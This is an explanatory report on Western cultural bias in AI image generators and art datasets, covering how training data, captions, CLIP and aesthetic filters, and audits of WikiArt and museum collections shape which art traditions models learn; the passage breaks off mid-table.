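# Cultural bias in AI systems trained on Western art canons, and how to adapt them to non-Western traditions

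## Western art canons and how image models learn pictures

Image generators are AI models that make pictures from written prompts. They learn from billions of images paired with text. Much of the material on art came from museums, publishers and websites in Europe and North America. A model trained this way tends to treat Western art, meaning the European and North American canon, as the default. Adapting it means changing its data, vocabulary, training or tests until it can work in another tradition by that tradition's own standards.

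Suppose someone asks an image generator for a Chinese ink landscape with mountains in mist, a river and a traveller on a path. *TangPoetryBench* (2026), a test of how well generators illustrate classical Chinese poems, gave four commercial systems a similar request and listed the techniques they could use, including *shuimo* (ink wash with graded tones) and *baimiao* (ink line without colour). In our invented example, the picture has soft grey edges, a paper grain and a red seal in the corner, but it uses European perspective. The river narrows towards a single vanishing point, and the hills shrink with distance as they would in a photograph taken from the bank. The example is not evidence of how often generators do this.

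A painter trained in the tradition would probably have built the space differently. Guo Xi, an eleventh-century landscape painter, described three "distances": high distance is the view up from the foot of a mountain to its peak, deep distance is the view from the front of the mountains into what lies behind them, and level distance is the view from a near mountain across to far ones. *Knowledge Graph for Intelligent Generation of Artistic Image Creation* (2025) compares this scheme with linear perspective, which Renaissance writers such as Alberti derived from geometry, and adds that Chinese painters could also move the viewpoint within one picture. *A Structured Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing Interpretive Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) lists blank space, along with brush and ink, among the main features of Chinese landscape painting. Both traditions depict depth, so the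 error in the imagined picture is how it organises depth.

### What a canon is and what keeps it in place

An art canon is the set of works and artists that institutions treat as the standard for teaching, collecting and judging art. Langfeld and Bauduin (2018), in *The canonisation of modernism*, write that it can be seen in places such as textbooks, the collections of leading museums, market prices and the UNESCO World Heritage List. Elkins (2021), in *The End of Diversity in Art Historical Writing*, separates the canon, which is only a list, from the order and the stories that people give it. A list of Manet, Cézanne and Picasso becomes a history when someone adds that Manet led to Cézanne, who led to Picasso. A large body of writing exists to justify that history.

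Museums, textbook authors and collectors tend to reinforce each other's choices. Scholars write about the art that museums show, teachers assign that writing, and collectors buy work by artists they have heard of. Langfeld and Bauduin single out New York's Museum of Modern Art, with its 1936 exhibition *Cubism and Abstract Art*, as a landmark in this process. The 2004 edition of H. W. Janson's *History of Art*, a standard survey textbook, was subtitled *The Western Tradition* (listed in caa.reviews). An essay on the teaching site Smarthistory criticizes even radical scholars for falling back on the traditional Western canon in introductory courses and squeezing everything else into "absurdly pared-down units".

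Canons change over time. The Russian painter Natalia Goncharova was nearly forgotten in the 1950s, but her pictures are now among the most expensive by any woman. Such changes can have causes outside scholarship. *Art history and the global* argues that the globalisation of the art market did more than postcolonial theory to widen art historians' interests. The essays in *Partisan Canons*, a 2007 collection edited by Anna Brzyski, identify nationalism and politics as other causes, and describe how hard it is to construct a canon where colonial rule had imposed European ideas of artistic value.

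Western museums have long had departments of East Asian or South Asian art. *Global Studies and the Humanities* says that older work from these regional traditions belonged in a museum, but that artists who continued them after about 1870 did not count as modern and were largely ignored by the art world. This is a problem for anyone assembling training data, because a tradition's old masters can be well represented while its living artists are almost absent.

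Elkins notes that histories of art outside the centre repeatedly explain local painters by comparing them to famous Western ones. One survey of Eastern European modernism presents *Bathing Youths*, by the Hungarian Vilmos Perlrott-Csaba, as a composition derived from Cézanne and Matisse. Elkins objects that this makes the painting uninteresting. A model that learns from the words next to pictures would also associate the painting with Cézanne and Matisse, because the text beside it names them.

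Four terms from art history recur below. *Form* is how a picture is made and organised. *A Framework for Critical Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Foka, 2024) lists line, shape, colour, texture, space and composition as elements of form. *Subject* is what the picture shows and what that stands for. *Genre* is a class of picture that a tradition recognises, often by subject. Genres differ between traditions. European academies recognised genres such as portrait and still life, while *HanMoVLM* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts Chinese painting into landscape, flower-and-bird, and figure. *Style* is the recognisable way in which an artist, school or period handles form. People writing prompts use the word much more loosely. For example, "in the style of Chinese ink painting" refers to a whole tradition that contains many styles.

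### One painting's way through an image generator

An album of landscapes dated 1674–76 is attributed to Wang Jian, a painter of the early Qing dynasty. The steps below show how one leaf of it could be used to train an image generator. Developers describe these steps in their technical reports, though the order varies and some steps happen more than once.

Before an image model can learn from a painting, someone has to photograph it and put it online with some text. The artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz, interviewed in *Is AI generating an 'averaged', one-sided, view of art history?* (Peh, 2023), points out that the Western canon is the most widely documented because it received most of the critical attention. Its share of actual datasets has to be counted. Digital processing also changes the picture. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) begins its training on random square crops, resized to 256 pixels a side.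 At that size individual brushstrokes largely disappear, and a square cut from a tall hanging scroll may include the mist or the summit but not the slope between them.

Then the leaf needs a caption. Because web text is messy, developers now generate new captions with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. *LLaDA-Image* captions its pictures "from image content alone", so a caption includes a title, a date or the name of a school only if the model can recover it from the image. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), by contrast, the captioner also receives the original web text and uses it where it is informative. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a mixture of original, machine-written and fused captions, partly because the originals include names that the captioner misses.

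A scholarly caption can leave out what viewers notice first. *Polytropos* (2026) compared a model's description of Wang Jian's album with the judgements of human readers. The model wrote about the literati tradition (painting by scholars) and historical precedents, while the readers began with the trees and rocks in the foreground. As the study says, this does not make the model's broad description false. But an image generator trained on such a caption would learn little about how words relate to the way the trees are painted.

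Filters then determine whether the leaf stays in the training data. *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft's report on a compact generator, describes reducing about 10 billion image and text pairs to about 1.3 billion. Its rules remove images that are nearly monochrome or nearly empty, have writing over more than 30% of their area, or are more than ten times as long as they are wide. These rules have sensible purposes, such as removing scanned documents and broken files, but they could also exclude ink paintings, which can be entirely in black ink, leave much of the paper blank, carry inscriptions, or take the form of long scrolls. Wang Jian's leaf might pass because it has some colour. *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*, the most famous Chinese handscroll, is over twenty times as long as it is high and would fail if photographed whole.

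Taste enters more openly when developers score images for beauty with an aesthetic predictor, a model that rates how much people will like each image with a single number. *WeLM-Image* (2026) says that its scorer captures "our internal criteria". *SeFi-Image* (2026) requires "a well-defined subject" in the pictures used for its last round of training, and a painting of a mountain half hidden in mist may not meet that requirement. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes layered filtering of this kind as normal practice. No particular filter is necessary, however. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an additional filter that was dropped because it made the model worse on most measures.

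#### Embeddings and CLIP

Many pipelines also check whether picture and caption belong together, and for this they commonly use CLIP or one of its relatives. CLIP is a model with two halves, one for images and one for text. Each half turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that one can treat as an arrow in space. The closeness of an image *u* and a text *v* is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

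cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

CLIP trains on batches of images with their captions. Training adjusts both halves of the model to raise the cosine for each true pair and lower it for every mismatched pair in the batch. After hundreds of millions of pairs, a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". A filter can then discard pairs whose score is too low, as *BlendFusion* (2026) does with CLIPScore.

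Images that a model places close together may not be similar in meaning. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) points out that reading geometric closeness as similarity is an interpretation, which holds only as far as the training data support it. He ran three CLIP-type models over the same 301 artworks and placed each work on a line between "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged". One model, SigLIP, put 59.4% of the works on the political side, while another put 4% there. OpenAI's CLIP also ranked Joseph Kosuth's neon pieces among the brightest images in the set, although the photographs are mostly black. Boisnard attributes this to the word "neon" in training captions, which had tied the pieces to light. The corpus is small and his axes depend on how he worded the poles, but disagreement this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models provide a neutral measure.

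Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?*, also found limits, particularly with aesthetic cues and artistic intent. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, observes that art platforms nevertheless use CLIP "out of the box", often without knowing which visual concepts its embeddings contain. If CLIP's training data rarely paired the phrase "level distance" with pictures that use it, an expert's caption for Wang Jian's leaf may score lower than "mountains and trees", and the filter would then discard the better text. This is an inference from how the filter works, and a developer could check it in an afternoon.

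#### Training, tuning and the prompt

The leaf now reaches the generator itself. In the method that *Mage-Flow* uses, the software compresses the picture into numbers *z*, mixes them with random noise *ε*, and trains the model to find the way back:

z_t = (1 − t) z + t ε

Here *t* runs from 0 (clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). Given the mixture and the caption, the model predicts the direction *z* − *ε*, from noise towards picture, and training reduces the squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error is an average over all the training pictures that fit both the caption and the noisy image. Early in generation, when the image is nearly all noise, many pictures fit, and the most common layout among them has the most weight.

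The preference for linear perspective comes from the pictures and captions, not from the formula. This may explain the flattened ink landscapes in the opening example. Captions often contain the word "ink", which goes with a certain grey texture, but they seldom describe how a picture organises its space, so the model has to base the layout on landscapes in general. Boisnard makes the broader point that a model uses its learned associations to fill in whatever a prompt leaves out. This explanation of the ink landscapes is still a conjecture, but it is testable. If it is correct, captions about form would be unusually valuable.

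After the main training comes preference tuning, in which the model produces several images for a prompt, a judge scores them, and further training moves the model towards the high scorers and away from the low ones. In *Mage-Flow*, the judge for prompts about beauty is another AI model that follows a written list of criteria. The list starts with photographic quality and lighting, followed by composition, colour harmony, texture and artistic style. Yang and colleagues, working with experts in Chinese art, instead list brush and ink, spirit resonance (roughly, the life in a picture) and artistic conception. They state that the evaluation of Chinese painting does not rely on realism or linear perspective. An ink landscape could still score well under Microsoft's criteria, but it would be judged partly by standards from outside its own tradition, and thousands of such scores push the model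 towards those standards.

Commercial systems often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 8,960 prompts for everyday scenes to three such systems and measured how much the rewritten text changed when a prompt named a country. It changed least for the United States. For Egypt, the rewriting added pyramids and sphinxes across unrelated topics. To test whether the rewriting itself affected the pictures, they gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, and the rewritten ones produced more stereotyped pictures. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings, and none of this work concerned painting. Still, anyone testing a commercial system on ink landscapes should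 check the rewritten prompt before attributing bias to the image model.

### Wrong things and wrong manner

Urman and colleagues measured errors of depiction, in which a picture shows a culture's people, places or objects wrongly or reduces them to a few stereotypes. Such errors are well documented. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) noted that a request for a "standard breakfast" almost always produced North American bacon and eggs. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) examined 396 generated images of 12 countries and found modern political symbols for Western nations and traditional, exotic ones for Eastern nations.

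An error of manner occurs when the robes, boats and pine trees in a picture are all correct, but the picture does not handle line, ink and space as the tradition does. Users described errors of this kind in *InkIdeator* (2026), a study of a design tool that draws on Chinese paintings. One said that the colours of a generated image were too heavy and resembled "a Western color scheme". Another found a face so prominent that the result looked like an illustration. These are individual users' remarks about individual pictures, so they illustrate the error but do not establish how common it is.

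Either error can occur without the other. A generator could paint a modern New York street in a flawless ink manner, or a historically accurate Song dynasty market in the manner of a French oil painting. The errors also need different remedies. Ten thousand new photographs of Chinese towns might correct the first kind but would teach a model nothing about brushwork. Studies of art and AI have mostly looked at content and symbols, as Yang and colleagues complain. The discussion below focuses on errors of manner.

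### The trouble with "non-Western"

In this report, "non-Western art" means everything outside the European and North American canon, though there are serious objections to the term. A Benin bronze, a Persian miniature and a Chinese handscroll have no common style and are grouped together only because textbooks on the Western canon omit them. Western and non-Western artists have also borrowed from each other. Giuseppe Castiglione, an Italian Jesuit who painted for Chinese emperors in the eighteenth century, brought European perspective to their court, and Van Gogh copied prints by Hiroshige. A test that marked every vanishing point as Western contamination would therefore reject genuine Chinese paintings.

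The biases of image models do not split neatly between Western and non-Western cultures. In the rewriting study, Finland, with prompts in Finnish, moved furthest from the default, and *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* found that image models depicted France and Germany as exotic.

Elkins calls "Western" and "non-Western" perhaps the least useful terms in the discussion. Scholars in Europe and North America mostly want to drop them, but scholars in East Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe still use them because the terms fit how they see their own position. A ban would override that self-description. Elkins often advises treating "Western" as a placeholder that lets a conversation proceed until someone needs a better word.

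The term "non-Western" is good enough for saying who was left out of a canon, which is a fact about institutions. It is too vague for instructions to a model or dataset labels, which need to name the tradition and, very often, the period and school.

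## Counting whose art is in the training and reference collections

An audit of an art collection calculates each tradition's share of the works. The hard part is deciding what to count, because reasonable choices can double or halve the result. The method is the same for training collections, which generators learn from, and reference collections, which researchers use to build and test classifiers. Most published counts cover reference collections because outsiders can access them.

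### What to count

An auditor can count works, artists or style labels. Wang Jian's album is one work by one artist, but it becomes several images if the museum photographs each leaf. For a generator, the image is usually the right unit, since every image is a separate training example. Counting artists is a useful check because it shows when one prolific painter accounts for most of a tradition's images. But it misses anonymous makers, such as the people who made the Ardabil Carpet in sixteenth-century Iran. Poulter and Ahmed (2023), in *Study examines cultural leanings of Wikimedia projects' visual art coverage*, argue that focusing on paintings by named artists already favours European culture, since the most celebrated art elsewhere may be textiles or calligraphy.

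Then someone has to assign each work an origin. Catalogues usually record the place of making or the artist's nationality, and both can mislead. *Representation of Non-Western Cultural Knowledge on Wikipedia* (Ahmed and Poulter, 2021) lists the Indonesian painter Raden Saleh as a non-Western artist, which makes sense in a study of who gets recognition. But he painted in oil on canvas in a style close to European Romanticism, so a hundred of his pictures would teach a model very little about other ways of organising space. An audit meant to guide adaptation needs a separate field for the tradition in which the artist worked.

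Many records give no origin. Suppose that *N* works come from the traditions of interest, *U* works have no stated origin, and *T* is the total. The true share *s* then lies between two bounds:

N / T ≤ s ≤ (N + U) / T

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) list 249,351 open images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York by department. Some departments cover a region, but others cover a medium or a period, such as photographs or modern art, and their names don't indicate where the art came from.

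| Departments | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Islamic, Egyptian and ancient West Asian art; Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 69,204 | 27.8% |
| European and American art, including Greek and Roman, medieval and the Robert Lehman Collection | 93,719 | 37.6% |
| Origin not clear from the department (drawings and prints, photographs, costume, arms, instruments, modern art, libraries) | 86,428 | 34.7% |

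The non-Western share is therefore between 27.8% and 62.4%. Dropping the unclear third gives 42.5%, but that estimate is sound only if the dropped works resemble the rest, and they probably don't. The largest of the unclear departments, Drawings and Prints, holds mostly European and American work, so the true share is likely to be near the bottom of the range. Western survey courses often begin with Egypt and Mesopotamia, and counting those two departments as part of the Western canon lowers the bottom of the range to 20.0%.

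Missing fields in catalogue records are rarely random, so they can skew a count of whose art a collection holds. *ArtiFact* (Duarte, Ovcharenko and Schelter, 2026) combines 651,045 records from three museums: 53.13% from the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, 38.26% from the Metropolitan and 8.61% from the Art Institute of Chicago. About 51% of the records have a location, and only about 17% have a culture. The Rijksmuseum supplies almost no culture labels, so its European prints are nearly absent from a count by culture, and "Japanese" is among the most frequent labels, alongside "Greek" and "American". A count by location gives a very different result, and an auditor who used only one of the two fields would miss the discrepancy. Most of the objects with a location are from Europe, and Japan and Iran are the only non-European countries in the top ten.

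A vision-language model might be good enough to fill in missing culture labels for a rough sort by continent, but for separating Chinese from Korean painting, someone who knows the difference should check a sample by hand. Duarte and colleagues planted errors in the records and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to find them. It caught 81% of the culture errors that named the wrong continent and 66% of those that confused adjacent cultures, but it failed to recognise 43% of the correct records as correct. In a separate test, two search systems using the same model had to find Chinese swords and often returned Japanese, Tibetan and Hittite objects.

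### What to compare the count with

A share of 5% is neither high nor low until it is set against something. One common measure is a representation ratio:

R = share of the collection / share of the reference

A value above 1 means over-representation. Minster, Kizhner and Zhitomirsky-Geffet report in *Exploring a cultural “filter bubble” in artwork databases of two large museums* that Japanese art makes up 4.7% of the records on the Metropolitan's website. Japan has about 1.5% of the world's people, so *R* is about 3 relative to population. Relative to the Rijksmuseum's open dataset, where the Japanese share is 2.3%, *R* is about 2. Nobody can calculate *R* relative to all surviving works of art, because they have not been counted.

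Each of these references has a case for it. In Wikimedia UK's *Non-Western Art and Artists Heavily Under-Represented on Wikipedia* (2021), Poulter argues from population that even equal coverage of Western artists and everyone else would favour the West, since Europe is only a sixth of the world. That is a good argument about whose culture readers get to see, but today's population is a poor guide to how many pictures a society made in 1650, and using it gives no weight to a tradition whose people have died out.

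Museum holdings are counts of real objects, but they also reflect what curators wanted, what donors gave and what colonial armies took, so an auditor who uses them as the baseline builds the Western canon into the measure. A count of surviving works would come closest to what a model could in principle learn from. But survival depends on climate, war and materials, and some art was never meant to last. Ahmed and Poulter also point out that European empires looted or suppressed many works in their colonies.

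None of these denominators is neutral, so auditors should explain why they chose the one they use. The number of images is often more useful than any ratio for adapting a model. One per cent of a billion images is ten million, which could be plenty if they have good captions. The share still matters for details that a prompt doesn't specify.

### WikiArt and its one non-Western style

Much of the research on computers and painting relies on WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia edited by volunteers. The common research version has 81,444 images in 27 styles. It is a snapshot of part of the site, which already held nearly 170,000 works when *A deep learning approach to clustering visual arts* (2021) described it. Even copies of similar size can differ in their labels. *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (2018) reports 1,119 artists in a download of 81,449 paintings, while Taylor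 and colleagues found 128 named artists in theirs, probably because most painters in the second copy are labeled "unknown". Counting artists by those labels would miss almost nine in ten of them.

The 27 styles run from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art and Minimalism. Flo and Grossmann (2026) note in *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* that only one of them, ukiyo-e (a Japanese genre of prints and paintings), lies outside the European and American canon. There are three labels for Cubism (Cubism, Analytical Cubism and Synthetic Cubism) and none for Chinese, Indian, Persian or African art.

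This has an odd consequence for a classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a style. A typical one computes a score *s* for every style and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The 27 probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier cannot output "none of these". It might label a Song dynasty landscape ukiyo-e because the picture looks East Asian, or Romanticism because of the mountains and mist. The landscape is a Chinese brush painting made centuries before the first ukiyo-e print. A Mughal miniature, painted in opaque watercolour for an Indian court, could be labelled ukiyo-e because of its outlines or Northern Renaissance because of its fine detail. These labels are guesses, but every available label is wrong. The classifier may also give a wrong label a very high probability, since the formula only compares each style with the other 26. A developer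 can add an "other" class or let the model abstain when its scores are low. Both remedies need testing on pictures from outside the canon, which WikiArt mostly lacks.

Researchers sometimes remove the one exception, ukiyo-e, too. In *Color Through Time*, Forni, Darmon and Benzaquen (2026) traced the use of colour from the fifteenth century onwards. They dropped ukiyo-e "to retain a more coherent corpus", because its materials, techniques and history differ from those of the other works. That left 69,486 paintings in 26 movements. This seems sensible for a study with "Western painting" in its title, but when many studies make the same choice, methods become standard without anyone having tried them on a non-Western picture. Forni and colleagues also removed nearly monochrome drawings and sketches, which would have skewed the colour statistics. Reusing that step on Chinese painting would risk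 losing much of the ink work.

*ArtBench* is balanced by style but not by culture. In *The ArtBench Dataset*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to correct the imbalance in WikiArt, which has 13,060 Impressionist works but only around a hundred in some other styles. They chose ten styles and took exactly 6,000 images of each, favouring artists with fewer works so that no one painter would dominate. Ukiyo-e makes up a generous tenth of the images, but Chinese ink painting is absent because it was not one of the ten styles. The dataset also excludes pictures whose longer side is more than twice the shorter, a limit that many hanging scrolls and nearly all handscrolls would exceed. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in their documentation that Indigenous and minority art is under-represented.

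### A hundred artists on each side

Ahmed and Poulter avoided having to classify an entire collection by drawing up matched lists of 100 Western and 100 non-Western artists, and did the same for artworks. They then measured how much material on each was in Wikipedia and two of its sister projects, Wikimedia Commons (which stores images and other media) and Wikidata (which stores facts as short statements that software can read). "Western" here covers Europe, Russia, North America and Australasia, except their Indigenous cultures, so Latin American artists such as Frida Kahlo count as non-Western.

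English Wikipedia's editors keep lists of "vital" topics, which supplied 78 of the Western artists. Ahmed and Poulter added 22 more from books and the press. The same lists included only three of the leading non-Western artists (Hokusai, Diego Rivera and Kahlo). To find the rest, Ahmed and Poulter cross-checked Wikipedia and Google lists, magazine rankings, academic books and national honours, and then consulted experts. They chose the non-Western artworks from lists of national treasures, museum highlights, auction records and the literature, again with expert advice.

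| What they counted | Western | Non-Western | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on the artists, all languages | 7,808 | 1,621 | 5 |
| Length of those articles, in bytes | 107 million | 15 million | 7 |
| Commons files on the artists | 185,509 | 8,980 | 21 |
| Wikipedia articles on the artworks | 2,570 | 165 | 16 |
| Length of those articles, in bytes | 25 million | 1.4 million | 18 |

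On Wikidata, the Western artists had just under four times as many statements as the non-Western ones, and the Western artworks nine times as many. All but one of the non-Western artists had a Wikidata entry, but only 34 of the 100 non-Western artworks did.

Of the totals in the table, the Commons figure is probably the most important for image models, and it is also the most lopsided. Leonardo da Vinci has 23,164 files there, while Su Shi, an eleventh-century Chinese painter, calligrapher and poet, has 267. Wikipedia's text matters too, because developers built chatbots partly from it, as Poulter observes in Wikimedia UK's *Let's culturally diversify the Internet*.

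The exact ratios depend on the lists of artists, which Ahmed and Poulter themselves call indicative. The Western list began with artists whom Wikipedia's editors had already marked as important, which would tend to favour artists with long articles, so some of the gap must come from selection. But the search for non-Western artists also relied on Wikipedia and Google, and selection alone is unlikely to have produced a 21-fold difference.

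Mitrovic (2025), in *Art history data across languages and regions*, found that six language editions of Wikipedia favour their own language's artists, but Ahmed and Poulter's figures suggest that this favouritism is limited. Chinese Wikipedia has 5.3 times as much text on the Western artists as on the non-Western ones, and Japanese Wikipedia has 8.4 times as much, compared with 4.0 times for English. Thai has the highest ratio, at about 42, while Urdu is one of the few editions with more text on the non-Western artists. Adding Chinese or Japanese web pages to a training set would therefore not necessarily correct the imbalance towards Western artists, at least if those pages resemble Wikipedia.

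### Why the same museums keep turning up

Art in a dataset usually comes from a museum that owned the work, photographed it, put the picture online and allowed people to reuse it. Works can be left out at any of these steps.

Minster and colleagues compared three sources of data on the Metropolitan Museum and the Rijksmuseum: each museum's public website, a bulk dataset and Wikidata. Asian cultures made up 16–18% of the Metropolitan's website and bulk dataset, but almost none of its 22,586 items on Wikidata, 90% of which came from the United States. Because all three databases describe the same museum, the drop must come from something about what people chose to publish or upload, not from the museum's holdings. At the Rijksmuseum, Asian cultures stayed below 5% in all three databases, which the holdings of a Dutch national museum are enough to explain. The study did not test causes, and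 its Wikidata counts date from around 2021.

Datasets of non-Western art can depend on foreign collections. *ArtBench* took its ukiyo-e from four American museums. An early dataset of 2,192 Chinese landscapes, which Liao and colleagues mention, drew partly on the Metropolitan Museum. When Ahmed and Poulter looked for institutions that had shared Islamic calligraphy on Commons, they found four in the United States and the National Library of Israel. A model trained on such sources learns the part of a tradition that foreign collectors bought. For Chinese landscape painting, the obvious check is to compare the dataset with the holdings of the palace museums in Beijing and Taipei.

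Licences narrow the supply further. *ArtiFact* includes only objects with public-domain images, which anyone may reuse. This rule keeps the dataset legal to share, but it removes most recent art. The Metropolitan's department of modern and contemporary art contributes just 865 of the 249,351 images that Taylor and colleagues used. So licensing, like museums' collecting habits, tends to leave out a tradition's living artists. Openly licensed datasets also exclude works, such as scrolls, that a museum has put online but does not allow others to reuse.

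Digitisation also costs money, since someone has to photograph, catalogue and host every object. Rich museums can do this for hundreds of thousands of works, but many others cannot. This is a plausible cause of the imbalance, but none of these studies compared budgets, so the size of its effect is unknown. *Biases in Generative Art* (2020) points out that dataset makers' preferences also play a part. Liao and colleagues say they picked their sources mainly for their abundant images in certain styles. Styles that museums have already digitised well are convenient to study, so they also end up in the next dataset.

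Uploading more pictures is the direct remedy, but a great many are needed. By early 2023, a partnership between the Khalili Collections and Wikimedia UK had put more than 1,100 images of Islamic and Japanese art on Wikimedia Commons. Ahmed and Poulter found a gap of about 176,000 files between the two lists of artists they compared.

### Newer collections and closed ones

*WeART* is a recent attempt at a broader collection, described in *StyleDecoupler*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent. Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) built it partly because they considered WikiArt too Western. It has about 280,000 works in 152 styles by 1,556 artists, only 3% of whom are also in WikiArt. They deliberately enlarged some categories, including traditional Chinese painting, digital art and children's illustration. But more styles and new artists do not by themselves make a collection less Western, and the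 paper gives no breakdown by country or tradition, so readers cannot work out the share of Chinese painting, Persian art or Yoruba art.

*WeART* shows why the contents of a reference collection matter. Jia and colleagues tested how well several models could retrieve pictures in the same style as a given one. CSD, a model trained to recognise artistic style, ranked a correct match first for 66.4% of queries on Realism in WikiArt, but for only 37.8% on Chinese art in *WeART*. Those two tasks may differ in difficulty, so it is more informative to compare models on the same pictures. Fine-tuning CLIP for art raised its score on WikiArt from 58.4% to 64.0% but lowered its score on the Chinese art from 52.5% to 41.1%, a decline that testing only on WikiArt would have missed.

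Outsiders cannot do even this much counting for commercial image generators. Stability AI disclosed that it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on datasets from LAION, a non-profit that collected links to 5.86 billion images and their web captions. Researchers could search those captions and see which websites the pictures came from. Taylor and colleagues contrast this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, for which the company described the training data only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". They suggest that lawsuits and public criticism have made developers more cautious about disclosure.

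Open museum images are probably in the training data of most current generators, since they are easy to find and safe to use. Only the developer can count how many of them are Chinese landscapes and how often each one appeared in training. A museum or school choosing between commercial generators can ask for these counts. If the developer refuses, the museum or school can only test what the generator produces.

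## Checking which art the automatic quality filters remove

Developers discard most of the images they collect. Their software typically filters first by the caption's language, then by how well the caption matches the image, and then by how attractive the image is. Later, during tuning, a preference model scores the generator's pictures. Any of these steps could remove a larger share of one tradition's art than another's, even though none of them uses culture as a criterion.

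The thing to measure is the pass rate, meaning the fraction of a group's images that survives a filter. If a group makes up a share *s* of the collection and passes at rate *p*, while the whole collection passes at rate *p̄*, its share afterwards is

s′ = s p / p̄

A group that passes at half the average rate therefore loses half its share, and a second filter can halve it again.

### Caption language and image-text similarity

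The best-documented pipeline is the one behind *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). It collected web images that had alt-text, the short description a page supplies in case the picture fails to load, and used a language detector on that text to sort them by language. The collection has 2.32 billion image-text pairs in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. Chinese accounts for 6.3% of the second group, or about 142 million pairs, one for every sixteen in English. The data for early Stable Diffusion included the English part and an "aesthetic" subset, also captioned only in English. A painting that a Chinese museum had posted with a Chinese caption could enter neither unless another site had posted it with an English one.

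Keeping only English captions can make a model worse at recognizing landmarks, which the usual tests don't measure. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP-type models on either English captions alone or worldwide captions translated into English. The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower. Worldwide data raised accuracy on landmarks from 43.8% to 49.5%, but lowered it on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, from 70.4% to 68.2%. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would therefore favor the English filter. Training on worldwide data first and then briefly on English data avoided most of the trade-off.

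The next filter uses CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its text. LAION dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, so it probably shaped the collection more than any judgement of beauty did.

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a filter of this kind on 12.8 million pairs from the web, keeping the 30% with the highest similarity. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed. By the formula above, their share rises to 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30, or about 57%, while only about 20% of all other captions pass. Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains also passed less often, and those from stock photo sites passed most often. For English text alone, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller but sometimes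 remained. The paper doesn't claim that culture causes this gap, since some websites have better alt-text than others, and a caption like "IMG_2034" should be removed regardless of who wrote it.

An experiment by Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), reported in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, comes closer to isolating the filter's effect. They compared a model trained on 5 billion English image-text pairs selected by CLIP with one trained on 5 billion random English pairs. The model trained on CLIP's selection did better on Western-centred tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. A different filter, which they had trained on multilingual data, had the same effect. These results show that similarity filters can reduce a model's cultural knowledge, but the diversity tests used household objects and landmarks, so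 they don't measure how much painting the filters remove.

Some newer pipelines use a wider range of checks. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes filtering original captions with both a Chinese version of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer multilingual model related to CLIP. *LLaDA-Image* uses a vision-language model to compare each caption with its picture and reject captions that describe things the picture doesn't show. Either approach should handle Chinese captions better than an English CLIP does.

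### How the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor works

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor gives an image a score on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP first turns the image into an embedding *u*, and then a small network of linear layers turns the embedding into a single number. In its simplest form the calculation is

score = w · u + b

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The title, date and tradition of the work play no part. The weights define one direction in CLIP's space, and a picture scores higher the further it lies in that direction, whether it is a wedding photograph or a Song dynasty hanging scroll. If CLIP fails to encode some quality of brushwork, that quality cannot affect the score.

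Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training data, partly through an unlisted video they found in LAION's chat server. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, trained the predictor on people's ratings of 428,632 images. About 60% of the images came from DPChallenge, an English-language site for photography contests, and dated from 2002 to 2012. Another 34% were early AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The remaining 6% were web images that 18 volunteers rated to help the predictor handle lettering better. A typical contest photograph had about 200 ratings, but a typical image in the other two sets had one.

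The contest voters also judged how good a photograph was for a given theme, such as skyscapes, while the predictor is supposed to estimate how much people like an image in general. The researchers who first collected these votes warned that scores without context are hard to interpret. They also found that the photographs voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional, but Schuhmann trained on the average scores, which don't show disagreement. He openly chose the network and the mix of data largely by his own taste, and invited others to improve on his work. None of the three sets of ratings was meant for judging paintings, including ink paintings.

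### The Metropolitan Museum and WikiArt audits

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on the Metropolitan Museum's 249,351 open images and on WikiArt. They counted how many images in each collection scored at least 6.5, a common cut-off for "high-quality" images, and how many scored at least 6. At the Metropolitan, 177 images scored at least 6.5 and 3,284 scored at least 6. The pass rates below are calculated from their counts.

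| Department | Images | 6.5 or above | 6 or above | Pass rate at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
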